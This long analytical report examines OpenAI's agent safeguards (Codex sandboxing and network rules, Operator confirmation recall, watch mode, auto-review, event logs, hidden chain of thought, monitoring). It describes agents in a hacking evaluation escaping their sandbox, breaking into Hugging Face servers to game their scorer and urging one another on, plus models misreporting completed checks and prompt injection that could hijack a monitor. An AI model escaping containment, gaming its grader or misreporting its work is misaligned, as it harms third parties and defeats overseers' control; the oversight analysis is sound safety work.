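The strict ban on internet access in Codex cloud lasted 18 days. On 3 June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that users could now give the agent internet access while it worked. He said the setting was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs", and that people should read about the risks carefully. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI intended it for uses such as installing or upgrading packages and running tests that need outside resources. The same update opened Codex to subscribers on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan, which increased the number of people who could choose this riskier option.

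The option let users limit the agent to particular websites and to types of request that read information without sending any. Willison, in *Codex agent internet access*, called the approach sensible but was wary of "Common dependencies", a preset list of 71 websites that distribute software packages, because any of them might offer a way to leak data. He thought OpenAI's advice to restrict the types of request was wise for that reason.

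OpenAI gave its reasons in its September *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025). It had started with a strict ban to reduce risks such as prompt injection while it gathered feedback. Users then told OpenAI that they understood the risks and wanted to choose how much access to give the agent. The addendum also notes that users sometimes forget to install a package during setup, and an agent without a connection can't fetch it.

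The forgotten package is a good reason to allow some access, though a short list of approved websites would usually solve that problem. The claim that users understood the risks is a weaker reason. Developers know more about network security than the average person using an agent to order groceries, but the addendum doesn't say how many users OpenAI asked or how it checked their understanding, and people who request a feature are likely to play down its dangers.

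The change also affects who is responsible for a leak. Before June 2025, a leak over the internet while Codex cloud was working would have meant that OpenAI's barrier had failed. Now a user who allows every website has gone against OpenAI's advice to limit access to trusted sites and review the results. By the white paper's reasoning, attention would shift to that user. But OpenAI chose to offer the unrestricted setting, and as the deployer it could have offered only the list of allowed websites.

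OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) repeats the same reasons almost word for word but describes the default settings differently. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had designed them "to be as safe and secure as possible", whereas in February 2026 it called them only "a robust baseline". Both documents describe the same defaults, with no network access and no edits outside the project, so the change may be only in the wording.

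OpenAI left open the possibility of revisiting ChatGPT agent's terminal restrictions and ban on memory, but the agent's release notes, which end in August 2025, mention no change to either. OpenAI may have changed a setting without announcing it before withdrawing the agent, but there is no public sign of this.

### How OpenAI restricts Codex for its own staff

OpenAI also restricts how its own staff use Codex. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, describes requirements that administrators set and individual users can't override. These requirements allow only the read-only and workspace-write modes, so OpenAI's developers can't turn on full access under this policy, though any individual customer can.

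The network rules are similarly strict. Codex can connect without approval to a few expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own websites and Microsoft's login page. It can't connect to Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text, which would make it easy to leak data. It needs approval to connect to unfamiliar websites. Web search may use only OpenAI's stored index, so staff can't switch to live results.

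Other settings make Codex more convenient to use. By default, Codex may write only within one project, but OpenAI also lets it write to its developers' usual working folders. Codex can run certain harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as viewing proposed code changes on GitHub or checking the state of a server cluster. OpenAI can block specific dangerous commands or hold them for approval. A second AI agent, instead of the employee, decides whether to approve some requests to leave the sandbox.

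These settings show what OpenAI considers prudent for its own code, and they are close to what the 2023 paper recommended. The agent can reach only known or approved network destinations, and the company logs what it allowed and denied. Business customers can impose the same requirements on their staff. Individual users have no administrator to rule out full access and must rely on the warning labels and their own restraint.

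### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after OpenAI described these settings, agents escaped from a sandbox that the company used to test research models. The sandbox was separate from Codex and all of OpenAI's other products, but the escape is the best available test of the white paper's warning, which specifically mentioned the development stage and agents with hacking skills.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI isolated the agents from the internet and meant them to work separately. Without any person telling them to, the agents communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging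 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The technical report that OpenAI published alongside this account is more specific about the extent of the damage. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI said that its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

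METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Two of its staff carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The numbers are estimates because there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

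The agents tried to escape because they were looking for a way to cheat on their tasks. Many had impossible tasks, because the software they were supposed to break into couldn't be exploited in the required way. OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Shavit and colleagues had predicted this kind of behaviour, writing that an agent might pursue its goal by getting a forbidden action to happen some other way.

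The 2023 paper's example of an agent emailing a person has a parallel here. One agent proposed writing a polite email to the owner of an outside dataset to request access, and asked the other agents to consent or object. A reply on the message board rejected the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Other agents saw what the group was doing, judged it unethical and left. The models had evidently learned some limits but didn't reliably keep to them. In one case, an agent paused because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO".

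OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox before the incident, and it had stopped some attempts to reach the internet. But once one agent found a way through, it could tell the others, and they could use it too. This differs from a learned limit, which can fail in one agent and hold in the next. METR found that working together let the agents reach milestones they could not have reached alone.

In late May, an internal team had already noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July,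 and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not detect the later activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The white paper called for agents to reach the world only through monitored channels, and the monitoring did raise alarms early, but the people who received them didn't yet understand what they meant.

The incident may not show how the products would behave, because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its customers' agents run with, including the usual standing instructions and the filters against dangerous hacking requests. It did so partly to measure what the models could do without them. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave models its production instructions and software, and their tendency to break into outside systems on the same test fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran this experiment itself, and its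 technical report describes the results as preliminary. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, about seven of the 700 attackers would remain, though they might not have got as far without hundreds of helpers.

The incident confirms the white paper's claim that a sandbox its builders had tested and trusted could fail to contain highly capable agents. It doesn't show that the sandbox on a Codex user's laptop will fail, because Codex users rarely run more than a thousand agents on impossible hacking tasks.

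OpenAI responded mostly by adding more independent barriers. Technical controls now stop high-risk research workloads from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly. If a task needs web content, these workloads can use only a stored copy. The agents' code has to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of computers, so that a single failure shouldn't open a way out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the internal services that sandboxed agents can still reach. In August it said some of this work was still in progress, and it had paused part of its training while it made changes.

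OpenAI is also working on the limits that models learn in training. It is expanding the training that rewards models for saying that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating in clever ways. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them.

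Shavit and colleagues asked how to test a sandbox without risking a real escape. OpenAI's answer is to have its own models regularly attack the new barriers in simulated break-ins. This should find weaknesses faster than occasional checks by human experts. But a sandbox that withstands today's models may not withstand the next one, so OpenAI will need to repeat the tests with each more capable model before relying on the sandbox to contain it.

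## When must a person approve an action?

A sandbox can block or allow a payment, but it cannot determine whether the user wants to pay. In the 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues argue that some actions, such as a large, irreversible payment, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance that the agent gets them wrong. They describe asking the user to authorise these actions beforehand as a standard way to limit an agent's worst failures.

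Suppose an agent sends one payment in 100 to the wrong account. The expected loss on a $2,000 payment is $20, which probably justifies a minute of checking, but on a $10 payment it is 10 cents, which most people wouldn't spend a minute to avoid. The amount above which a payment should need approval also depends on how reliable the agent is, and Shavit and colleagues leave open how a deployer should set it. They also ask whether some acts, such as forming a legal contract, should always need the user's approval.

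Approval only helps if the user understands what they are approving. Someone who sees only "Submit this form?" can't tell that the agent entered an old address two pages earlier. Shavit and colleagues call this the key challenge and expect the deployer to make sure the user has enough context to see what the action would do. They suggest showing the agent's reasoning next to the request.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also warns that a user who has to approve many actions must decide quickly on each one, so approval may become a "rubber stamp" that no longer catches anything harmful. It mentions a minimum review time as a possible remedy for high-stakes actions. It is hard to reduce this risk while also giving users more context, because context adds reading to every request, and someone who already gets too many requests is unlikely to read it.

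### How Operator decides when to ask

OpenAI ranked tasks and steps by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be reversed. Operator refused the riskiest, could do the least risky freely, and needed the user's confirmation for those in between. OpenAI lists purchases, sending emails and deleting calendar events among the actions that needed confirmation.

Operator asked for confirmation only before the final step, so a user buying a pair of shoes confirmed once, when placing the order. If it had asked before every click, the user would have received dozens of requests and stopped reading them long before the one for the order.

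The harm an action does doesn't always match how hard it is to undo. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails do little damage. A user can recreate a deleted calendar event in a minute, but only if they remember what it was. Operator asks for approval in both cases, which is cautious, but the user gets the same kind of request for a thank-you note as for a resignation letter.

OpenAI gives two examples of what users saw. In one, the user asks Operator to email a request for a password reset. Operator drafts the email, tells the user it has done so and asks whether to send it. In the other, the user asks it to delete every email under a certain Gmail label. Operator selects the emails, says it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. Both times, the screen shows the draft or the selected emails beside the question.

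This is a fair answer to the worry about context, at least for short tasks. The user can read the whole email before it goes out. The deletion is harder to check, because a user with 400 emails under that label would have to scroll through them to find the one worth keeping, and Operator's question doesn't include the number of emails selected. A wrong date on a reminder is also easy to miss, because the user has to remember the right one.

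Some people disliked the confirmations for the opposite reason. When Operator came out, the technology news site Futurism wrote that having to approve important steps undermined the idea of an agent that acts on the user's behalf. The article also quoted a user who was annoyed that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". These complaints are compatible because a fixed list of actions can help an agent identify consequential steps without helping it notice when it is confused.

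### What 92% recall means for a user

OpenAI tested Operator's confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator's average recall was 92%, so it went ahead without asking in 8% of the cases where it should have asked.

At a 92% rate of asking for approval, Operator is still likely to miss a request over repeated use. If someone gives it ten tasks that each include one action needing approval, and the misses are independent, the chance that it asks every time is 0.92^10, or about 43%. That leaves about a 57% chance that it takes at least one of those actions without asking.

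Real misses are probably not independent. The 92% average over 20 categories could come from scores of 99% in half of them and 85% in the other half. Someone who only buys groceries might then almost never see a miss, while someone who spends the day reorganising calendars would see several.

An action taken without asking may also be correct. Before OpenAI added safeguards, about 5 in 100 everyday tasks ended in an error that was hard to undo or potentially serious. If Operator fails to ask for approval 8% of the time, whether or not it is making a mistake, such an error goes through without approval in about 0.4% of tasks, or one in 250. The real rate could be higher, because an agent that misreads a page may both choose the wrong action and fail to recognize that it needs approval.

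OpenAI doesn't explain how it estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but the number is close to Operator's recall. If Operator asks for confirmation 92% of the time when it should, confirmations can't prevent much more than 92% of the errors, and they prevent that many only if the user catches every error they are shown. A 90% reduction would therefore require users to catch nearly all of those errors, even when they are tired or in a hurry.

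If users caught only half of the errors they were asked about, serious errors would fall by 46%, and about 2.7 tasks in 100 would end in one, compared with 0.5 under OpenAI's estimate. The estimate could be right if the missed confirmations were mostly on harmless actions, or if users read more carefully than people usually read pop-ups. But OpenAI's test measured what the agent did, and the benefit also depends on how users respond.

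Recall also doesn't measure how often an agent asks needlessly. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its users would soon approve everything without looking. The share of confirmations that were unnecessary would help readers judge this risk, but OpenAI left it out of the system card. A deployer could measure users' attention directly by putting known mistakes into a trial run and counting how many of them users reject. Shavit and colleagues left open the question of how to evaluate whether human oversight is meaningful, and this test would partly answer it.

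### Later figures

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model, and trained the new model on extra examples of when to confirm and when to refuse. OpenAI reported that the confirmation rate on the same test rose from 92% to 94%, and that the new model asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI kept the older model in the API.

ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% two months later. OpenAI calls this an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were errors in the test. If half of the failures were test errors, the true rate would be 95.5%, and the chance that the agent takes at least one of ten actions without asking would fall from about 61% to 37%.

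The ChatGPT agent card also has lower scores for the older products than their own cards do.

| Product | Recall in its own card | Recall in the ChatGPT agent card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, first version | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 version | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

OpenAI had presumably changed the test or how it graded the answers, so the drop from Operator's original 92% to ChatGPT agent's 91.0% doesn't show that the agent got worse. In the ChatGPT agent card, ChatGPT agent is level with the first Operator and about a point below the second, and differences that small may be noise.

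In tests of actions that OpenAI classed as critical, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation 100% of the time before editing permissions, such as those on a shared document, and before completing a financial transaction. It asked 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes communications. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten such messages would be sent without confirmation is about 1%. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it tested, though a score of 99.9% normally requires several hundred.

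These results fit the white paper's argument better than the overall average does. Shavit and colleagues wanted approval for decisions where even a small chance of error is too much, and a payment fits that description better than a calendar entry. The separate score for high-stakes communications also suggests that by July 2025 OpenAI could distinguish the resignation letter from the thank-you note, at least for testing. The three critical categories don't include contracts, although a purchase or an important email may well create one.

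Confirmations also protect personal information. An agent with access to the user's files could type a passport number into a form that didn't need it. OpenAI manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks where this was likely, and the agent never mistakenly shared sensitive data without asking. This is weak evidence, because an agent that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all eight.

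### Watch mode

A confirmation covers only one step, but on some websites the user may want to watch the whole task. On an email site, for instance, Operator might reveal something private before it reaches the final step. OpenAI therefore added watch mode, which pauses the agent on certain sites when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The warning for Gmail explains that the site handles sensitive data and lets the user keep the task paused or return to monitoring it.

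OpenAI extended watch mode in ChatGPT agent. It started when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI doesn't explain the longer duration, but it makes sense because an agent that has read someone's inbox still has the contents available when it moves on to an unrelated website.

Watch mode resembles the white paper's periodic time-outs, since both limit how long an agent can run unattended. But time-outs occur after a set period during any task, while watch mode applies only in sensitive places and depends on whether the user is present. An agent that spent three hours comparing hotels on public websites would not have triggered watch mode.

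Watch mode also made it easier to resume. Shavit and colleagues wanted a human to review the agent before it continued, but in watch mode the user only had to return to the page, and could do so without checking what had happened so far. The user could also keep the page open without paying attention, for example while talking on the phone.

Even so, watch mode was useful because it gave users a second chance to catch emails that Operator should have asked about. If Operator failed to ask before 8% of emails, and a watching user noticed half of those in time, only 4% would go out unchecked. But the user can't do anything else while watching, which removes much of the reason for using an agent to answer email.

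### When Codex asks

Operator and ChatGPT agent relied on the model to recognise when an action needed approval, so they sometimes failed to ask. When Codex runs on a user's computer, a sandbox enforces the requirement, and an action that crosses its boundary fails if the model hasn't asked first. The boundary is a cruder test of an action's importance, however, because it requires approval for a harmless download but not for a destructive edit inside the project.

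A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex asks for approval. OpenAI defined three common policies. Under "untrusted", Codex asked before running any command outside a set of read-only operations that OpenAI considered safe. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under "never", it doesn't ask.

| Policy | Read a file | Run the project's tests | Download a package |
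|---|---|---|---|
| untrusted (retired in August 2026) | Goes ahead | Asks first | Asks first |
| on-request | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Asks first |
| never | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Blocked |

The "never" setting stops Codex from asking for approval but leaves the sandbox in place, so Codex does what it can within those limits. This suits automatic jobs that run at night, when nobody is there to answer. Combining "never" with full access is dangerous because Codex then runs without a sandbox or human approval.

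Codex also has a "granular" policy, which lets users continue to receive some kinds of request and reject others automatically. For example, a developer could still answer requests to leave the sandbox but have Codex refuse every request for additional permissions.

Codex has a separate approval rule for connected apps, because an app can delete a document on a remote server without touching the user's files. Codex can ask for approval when an app's tool is labelled as having side effects. OpenAI says that Codex always asks if the tool is labelled destructive, even if it is also labelled read-only. This is similar to Operator's ranking by reversibility, but it depends on the app's maker labelling the tool correctly.

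OpenAI offers several ways to reduce the number of approval requests. In its account of how its own staff use Codex, OpenAI explains that a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Users can also write lasting rules that allow particular commands, which lets them decide carefully once instead of rushing through repeated requests. Users risk approving more than they meant to, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends narrow rules, such as one for the command that runs a project's tests, over a rule that allows an entire programming language.

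### The end of the "untrusted" policy

OpenAI withdrew the "untrusted" policy on 20 August 2026. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, tested the new version and found that Codex refused to start if a user's settings still contained the old value. The refusal at least prevents a cautious user from unknowingly working under a looser policy.

The obvious replacement, "on-request", isn't equivalent to "untrusted". According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), "untrusted" gave security teams two layers of protection, because Codex asked about commands that could change something even when the sandbox would have allowed them. Under "on-request", the same commands run without approval if they stay inside the project. Crosley concludes that the replacement is less safe for anyone who lets Codex write to a project. A user who wants more control can make the project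 read-only, so that every edit needs approval, or write rules that make Codex ask before particular commands. But OpenAI applies those rules to commands that run outside the sandbox, so they don't restore the old check on everything inside it.

The new version is stricter in one respect because OpenAI also removed the list of safe commands. In a project that the user has marked as untrusted, Codex now asks before every command unless a rule allows it. This protects people who open a stranger's code. It may also lead them to approve a long series of harmless commands that list or read files, which teaches people to approve requests without reading them.

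The change notes Crosley quotes don't give a reason for the withdrawal, but it is consistent with OpenAI's view that a good sandbox makes most questions unnecessary. That view is reasonable for a developer whose project has a complete backup, but less convincing for half-finished edits that exist nowhere else.

OpenAI has also improved its approval requests. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's change notes, lists two such changes. Since 5 November, users have been able to expand the details of a proposed edit while the approval request is open. Since 12 November, approval notifications have shown more of the command and have distinguished requests to type into the terminal from requests for network access. These changes are small, but they give users enough context to judge an action before approving it, as the white paper recommended.

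### Auto-review

On 23 April, OpenAI (2026) announced auto-review, a more radical answer to frequent approval requests in Codex. A second AI agent decides on eligible requests instead of the user. The sandbox and approval policy stay the same, so Codex still has to ask for approval in the same situations.

OpenAI lists five situations that trigger a review:

- a command needs permissions that the sandbox doesn't give it
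- the sandbox or a network rule has blocked a connection
- Codex wants to edit a file outside the folders it may write to
- a connected app's tool requires approval
- Codex wants to open a new website in its browser

Routine work inside the sandbox doesn't trigger a review. Even with auto-review, some decisions still go to the user. For example, Codex must ask the user for access to another application on their computer before operating it.

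OpenAI designed the reviewer to stop Codex from sending private data or passwords to destinations the user has no reason to trust, searching for login details, weakening the computer's security in a broad or lasting way, or doing damage that is likely to be irreversible. The last of these is the white paper's main case for human approval.

The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the results of relevant tools. It doesn't receive the main agent's private reasoning. It can look up missing information without changing anything, though it rarely does.

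It then assesses how risky the action is and whether the user has authorised it. Under the policy OpenAI describes, low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if no rule forbids them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. If Codex asks to delete an old test database, the reviewer can find evidence of authorisation in the instruction "delete the old test database", but not in a request for a faster website. An action also doesn't run if the review breaks down or takes too long.

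After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's explanation and must find a safer way to continue or stop and ask the user. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty, Codex abandons its current turn. The user can approve a specific denied action for one retry, but the reviewer takes that approval into account when it checks the action again and may still refuse. In this one respect, auto-review is stricter than sending requests to the user, who could approve any of them.

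Auto-review is optional. Codex sends requests to the user by default, and companies can restrict which kind of reviewer their staff may choose. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a documentation page in Chinese, describes the choice in the ChatGPT desktop app, where the same modes govern what ChatGPT does on the user's computer. "Ask for approval" is always available in the menu, and OpenAI recommends starting with it for most tasks. Auto-review and full access appear in the menu only after the user turns them on in the settings, and the app doesn't select either one automatically. These steps matter more now that the modes also apply to people who use ChatGPT for office work and have no experience with sandboxes.

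OpenAI built auto-review because users had to choose between answering frequent approval requests and granting full access with no oversight. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* presents the reviewer as an alternative to both. With auto-review, OpenAI found that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approved around 99% of the requests it received. For its own developers, OpenAI wanted to keep Codex working on routine tasks while still stopping riskier actions.

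OpenAI's best argument is the comparison with full access. A user who has switched off all protection because of constant approval requests is safer with an imperfect reviewer and a working sandbox. A user who reads each request, and would have kept doing so, mostly saves time.

### Does auto-review solve the rubber-stamp problem?

OpenAI's two figures are easier to picture for a developer whose agent makes 200 requests in a day. Reading each one for 15 seconds would take 50 minutes. If the reviewer's judgement is a good guide, about 198 would be fine, and few people can stay alert for the other two. With auto-review, the developer would have to deal with about one request and could spend ten minutes on it.

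The figures also suggest that about half of the denials never reach a person. If the reviewer rejects two of every 200 requests and Codex stops for the user after only one of those rejections, it must have found another way to continue after the other. This estimate assumes that both figures, which are rounded, come from similar sessions, but it fits OpenAI's remark that Codex often recovers by itself after a denial.

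A high approval rate is not evidence of good judgement, though, because a reviewer that accepted everything would approve 100% of requests. The important measure is how many harmful requests the reviewer stops, and in its summary OpenAI claims only that it catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped". OpenAI also warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, particularly in unusual situations, and does not guarantee security.

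Auto-review should be judged against the people who would otherwise answer the requests. Suppose that 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful. An automatic reviewer that catches nine of them is worse than a careful engineer who catches all ten, but much better than a tired one who catches three. The case for auto-review is therefore stronger for someone who thinks users already approve most requests without reading them than for someone who thinks users read them.

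Human approval can also serve purposes other than reliability, such as settling who is liable, according to earlier work that Shavit and colleagues cite in a footnote. If a user approves the purchase of a plane ticket, the user takes on more of the responsibility for it. Under auto-review, one OpenAI agent approves another's request, so no person has approved that particular action. The user accepted some risk by choosing auto-review, but if the action turns out to be a mistake, OpenAI supplied both the agent that made it and the agent that failed to catch it.

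The reviewer can also use only information that is in the session or that it can look up. A user may remember something that was never mentioned in the conversation, such as that a colleague still needs an old database or that a client has asked for no changes before Monday. A user who reads the approval request can apply that knowledge just before the action is taken, and a more intelligent reviewer wouldn't fully replace this benefit.

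The white paper recommends using a second AI system to check the first, but treats this as separate from user approval. It also says that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval beforehand. By that standard, auto-review is a sensible replacement for the user's consent when Codex needs to download a common package or read a file in a neighbouring folder. The app shows the reviewer's decisions, sometimes with a risk assessment, so the user can review them later and undo the result.

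An AI reviewer is a poor replacement for human approval when the action is irreversible and the stakes are high. OpenAI's policy partly addresses this, since the reviewer is supposed to refuse actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. But an AI system still decides which actions those are, and the white paper argued that such decisions need human approval because even a small chance of error is too much.

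A mixed arrangement would serve users better than either extreme. The reviewer could handle routine requests, which are the large majority, while a short list of actions always went to a person. That person would then have time to read each request properly. OpenAI appears to be moving in this direction. According to Releasebot, the documentation for the 5 November 2026 release covers command rules that "require fresh human approval". A company could use such a rule for the command that deletes its customer database and leave downloads to the reviewer.

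## What can users and OpenAI see of an agent's actions and reasoning?

Most of what an agent does needs no approval, so users can catch mistakes in that work only if they can see it. Legibility, the fourth practice on the 2023 list, lets them see it. Automatic monitoring, the fifth, uses a second AI system to check the agent's work, because few people have time to read all of it.

Shavit and colleagues think it may be particularly important to give the user a ledger of the agent's actions. Keeping a ledger hardly slows the agent down, so it can cover far more actions than a user could approve one by one. Shavit and colleagues also suggest showing the agent's reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they act, and a user who reads them may notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. In the cheesecake example, a ledger would list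 a search for flights to Japan, and the chain of thought might explain why the agent thought the user wanted to fly there. Deployers could also show what the agent receives from its tools and from other agents, which would help users notice an outsider trying to manipulate the agent.

The white paper warns against relying fully on the written reasoning. Early research had found that models sometimes don't use the reasoning they write down, so trusting it may give users a false sense of security. The reasoning may also be too long to read, since agents were already starting to write thousands of words per action in 2023. At 2,000 words per action, a 50-step task would take nearly seven hours to read. Future systems might reason in a compressed form that people can't read at all, which Shavit and colleagues say could significantly reduce safety and accountability. Asking an agent afterwards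 why it did something doesn't help, because it is likely to make up an explanation.

### What each product shows

Operator's users could watch its remote browser, so they saw roughly what the model saw. When watch mode paused a task, OpenAI displayed a warning and suggested expanding the browser view to follow the agent more closely. Watching the browser is a good way to spot a wrong item in a shopping cart, but it is less useful to someone who comes back after 20 minutes, and it doesn't show why the agent chose the item.

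According to the AI Agent Index's entry on ChatGPT agent, an activity view listed the agent's reasoning and actions, and a desktop view showed a simplified picture of its open windows and what was happening in them. The activity view came close to what the white paper had proposed, putting the ledger of actions and the reasoning in one place. Users needed this view more than they did with Operator, because ChatGPT agent could also work in a text browser and a terminal, and a user watching only the visual browser would have missed what it did there.

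Codex produces code, so its users can judge the result as well as the process. Before they accept a change, they can inspect the diff, which lists the lines the agent added or removed. OpenAI also trained the first version of Codex to cite terminal logs and files as evidence of what it had done. If Codex reports that all tests passed, the user can check the log of the test run.

A test log is better evidence than the agent's account of its reasoning, because the program that ran the tests generated it. But the agent chooses which logs to cite, and if it ran only 40 of 50 tests, a log of 40 passing tests may not show that it skipped the other ten.

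Citations are also useful because many users read only the agent's final message, which may be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for false claims in these messages, such as reports of checks that the model never made. On coding tasks that OpenAI picked to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. In another test, where the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI left out the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour, so the rates should be lower in everyday use. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have lost some of this improvement, given how often it failed to mention known obstacles.

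### Codex's event logs

Companies can get a more complete ledger. Codex can export its event logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring programs can read. The events that OpenAI lists include:

- the user's prompts
- decisions to approve or reject an action
- the results of the tools that Codex used
- its use of MCP servers, which connect it to outside tools and data
- connections that the network proxy allowed or blocked

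Enterprise and Edu customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's Compliance Platform.

OpenAI argues that ordinary security logs record what happened on a computer, but security staff have to work out why. If Codex deletes a folder, the computer's log may record only the deletion, while the Codex log can show that the user had asked for more disk space and that someone approved the command.

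OpenAI's list of events, which may be incomplete, does not include the agent's reasoning. Without that reasoning, an investigator has to infer the agent's purpose from the user's request and the agent's actions. These are often enough to tell whether the user asked for the deletion, but less likely to show whether the agent misunderstood the request or understood it and went beyond it.

Shavit and colleagues asked how users could find the few of an agent's many actions that are most likely to be mistaken. OpenAI's security team uses an AI triage agent for this. When security software reports that Codex has done something unusual, the triage agent reads the Codex logs from around that time, including the original request and any approvals. The security team then uses its analysis to decide whether the behaviour was normal, a harmless mistake or something that needs action. A person using Codex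 at home usually has no such team and has to look through the record alone.

These logs also let an employer read what its staff typed. The white paper warns that people may censor themselves if they don't know how others will use a record of their sessions. An employee might, for example, avoid asking Codex to explain a basic concept. In OpenAI's published settings, a separate line turns on prompt logging, so a company concerned about its staff's privacy could presumably leave prompts out and still record the agent's actions.

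### Do users see the raw reasoning or a summary?

The AI Agent Index describes ChatGPT agent's chain of thought as visible but doesn't specify whether users saw the raw text. They most likely saw a summary. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it would hide the raw chain of thought and show users a summary written by a model. ChatGPT agent's model is in the same family as o3, a successor to o1.

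The restriction still seems to apply to newer models, even for some outside testers. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, including two with access to a version whose chain of thought was visible. Apollo had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when it measured how often the models wrote that they might be in a test.

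OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. If the raw reasoning were visible, a competitor could use it to train its own model.

OpenAI hides the model's reasoning partly to keep it useful for monitoring. The company wanted the model to write its thoughts freely so that it could check them for signs of manipulation. If OpenAI trained the model to make its reasoning presentable to customers, the model might learn to leave out exactly the thoughts a monitor should see. But without that training, the reasoning may contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to see.

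This is a reasonable argument, and a summary also spares users from reading 100,000 words. But summarizing adds another point where information can get lost. The chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and the summary may then omit the one sentence that would have worried the user. Users can't check the summary against the original, as OpenAI can. Shavit and colleagues asked whether deployers should have to show users their agents' "internal monologue". OpenAI has shown users an edited version and kept the original for its own monitoring.

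### The case for a second AI

The second AI in the white paper's proposal could be a simple classifier that sorts activity into acceptable and suspicious, or a language model that reasons about what it reads. Either would be much faster and cheaper than a human reviewer, and might also detect things a person can't, such as an image subtly altered to mislead the agent.

Shavit and colleagues call monitoring a "double-edged sword". Having the same model reread everything the agent writes may double the computing cost, which rises further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller monitor costs less but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent, although recognising a mistake is often easier than doing the task correctly. Companies that compete on price may be tempted to cut back on monitoring. Monitoring can also require the deployer to store sensitive sessions, and an authoritarian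 government could use the same tools to control people.

The monitor may also fail for the same reason as the agent. A malicious instruction that hijacks the agent could also hijack a monitor that reads it, and the attack would go unreported. If an agent falls for 5% of attacks and its monitor independently misses 5%, one attack in 400 succeeds unnoticed. That rises to one in 20, the same as with no monitor, if the monitor misses exactly the attacks that fool the agent.

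### Operator's prompt-injection monitor

The seven practices in OpenAI's 2023 white paper don't cover hijacking, but preventing it became a main purpose of OpenAI's product safeguards. The ChatGPT agent system card puts prompt injection first in its table of product risks and lists six kinds of protection against it, and two against the agent's own mistakes. The white paper had proposed monitoring mainly to check whether an agent was serving its user's goals, but monitoring became one of the defences against attackers.

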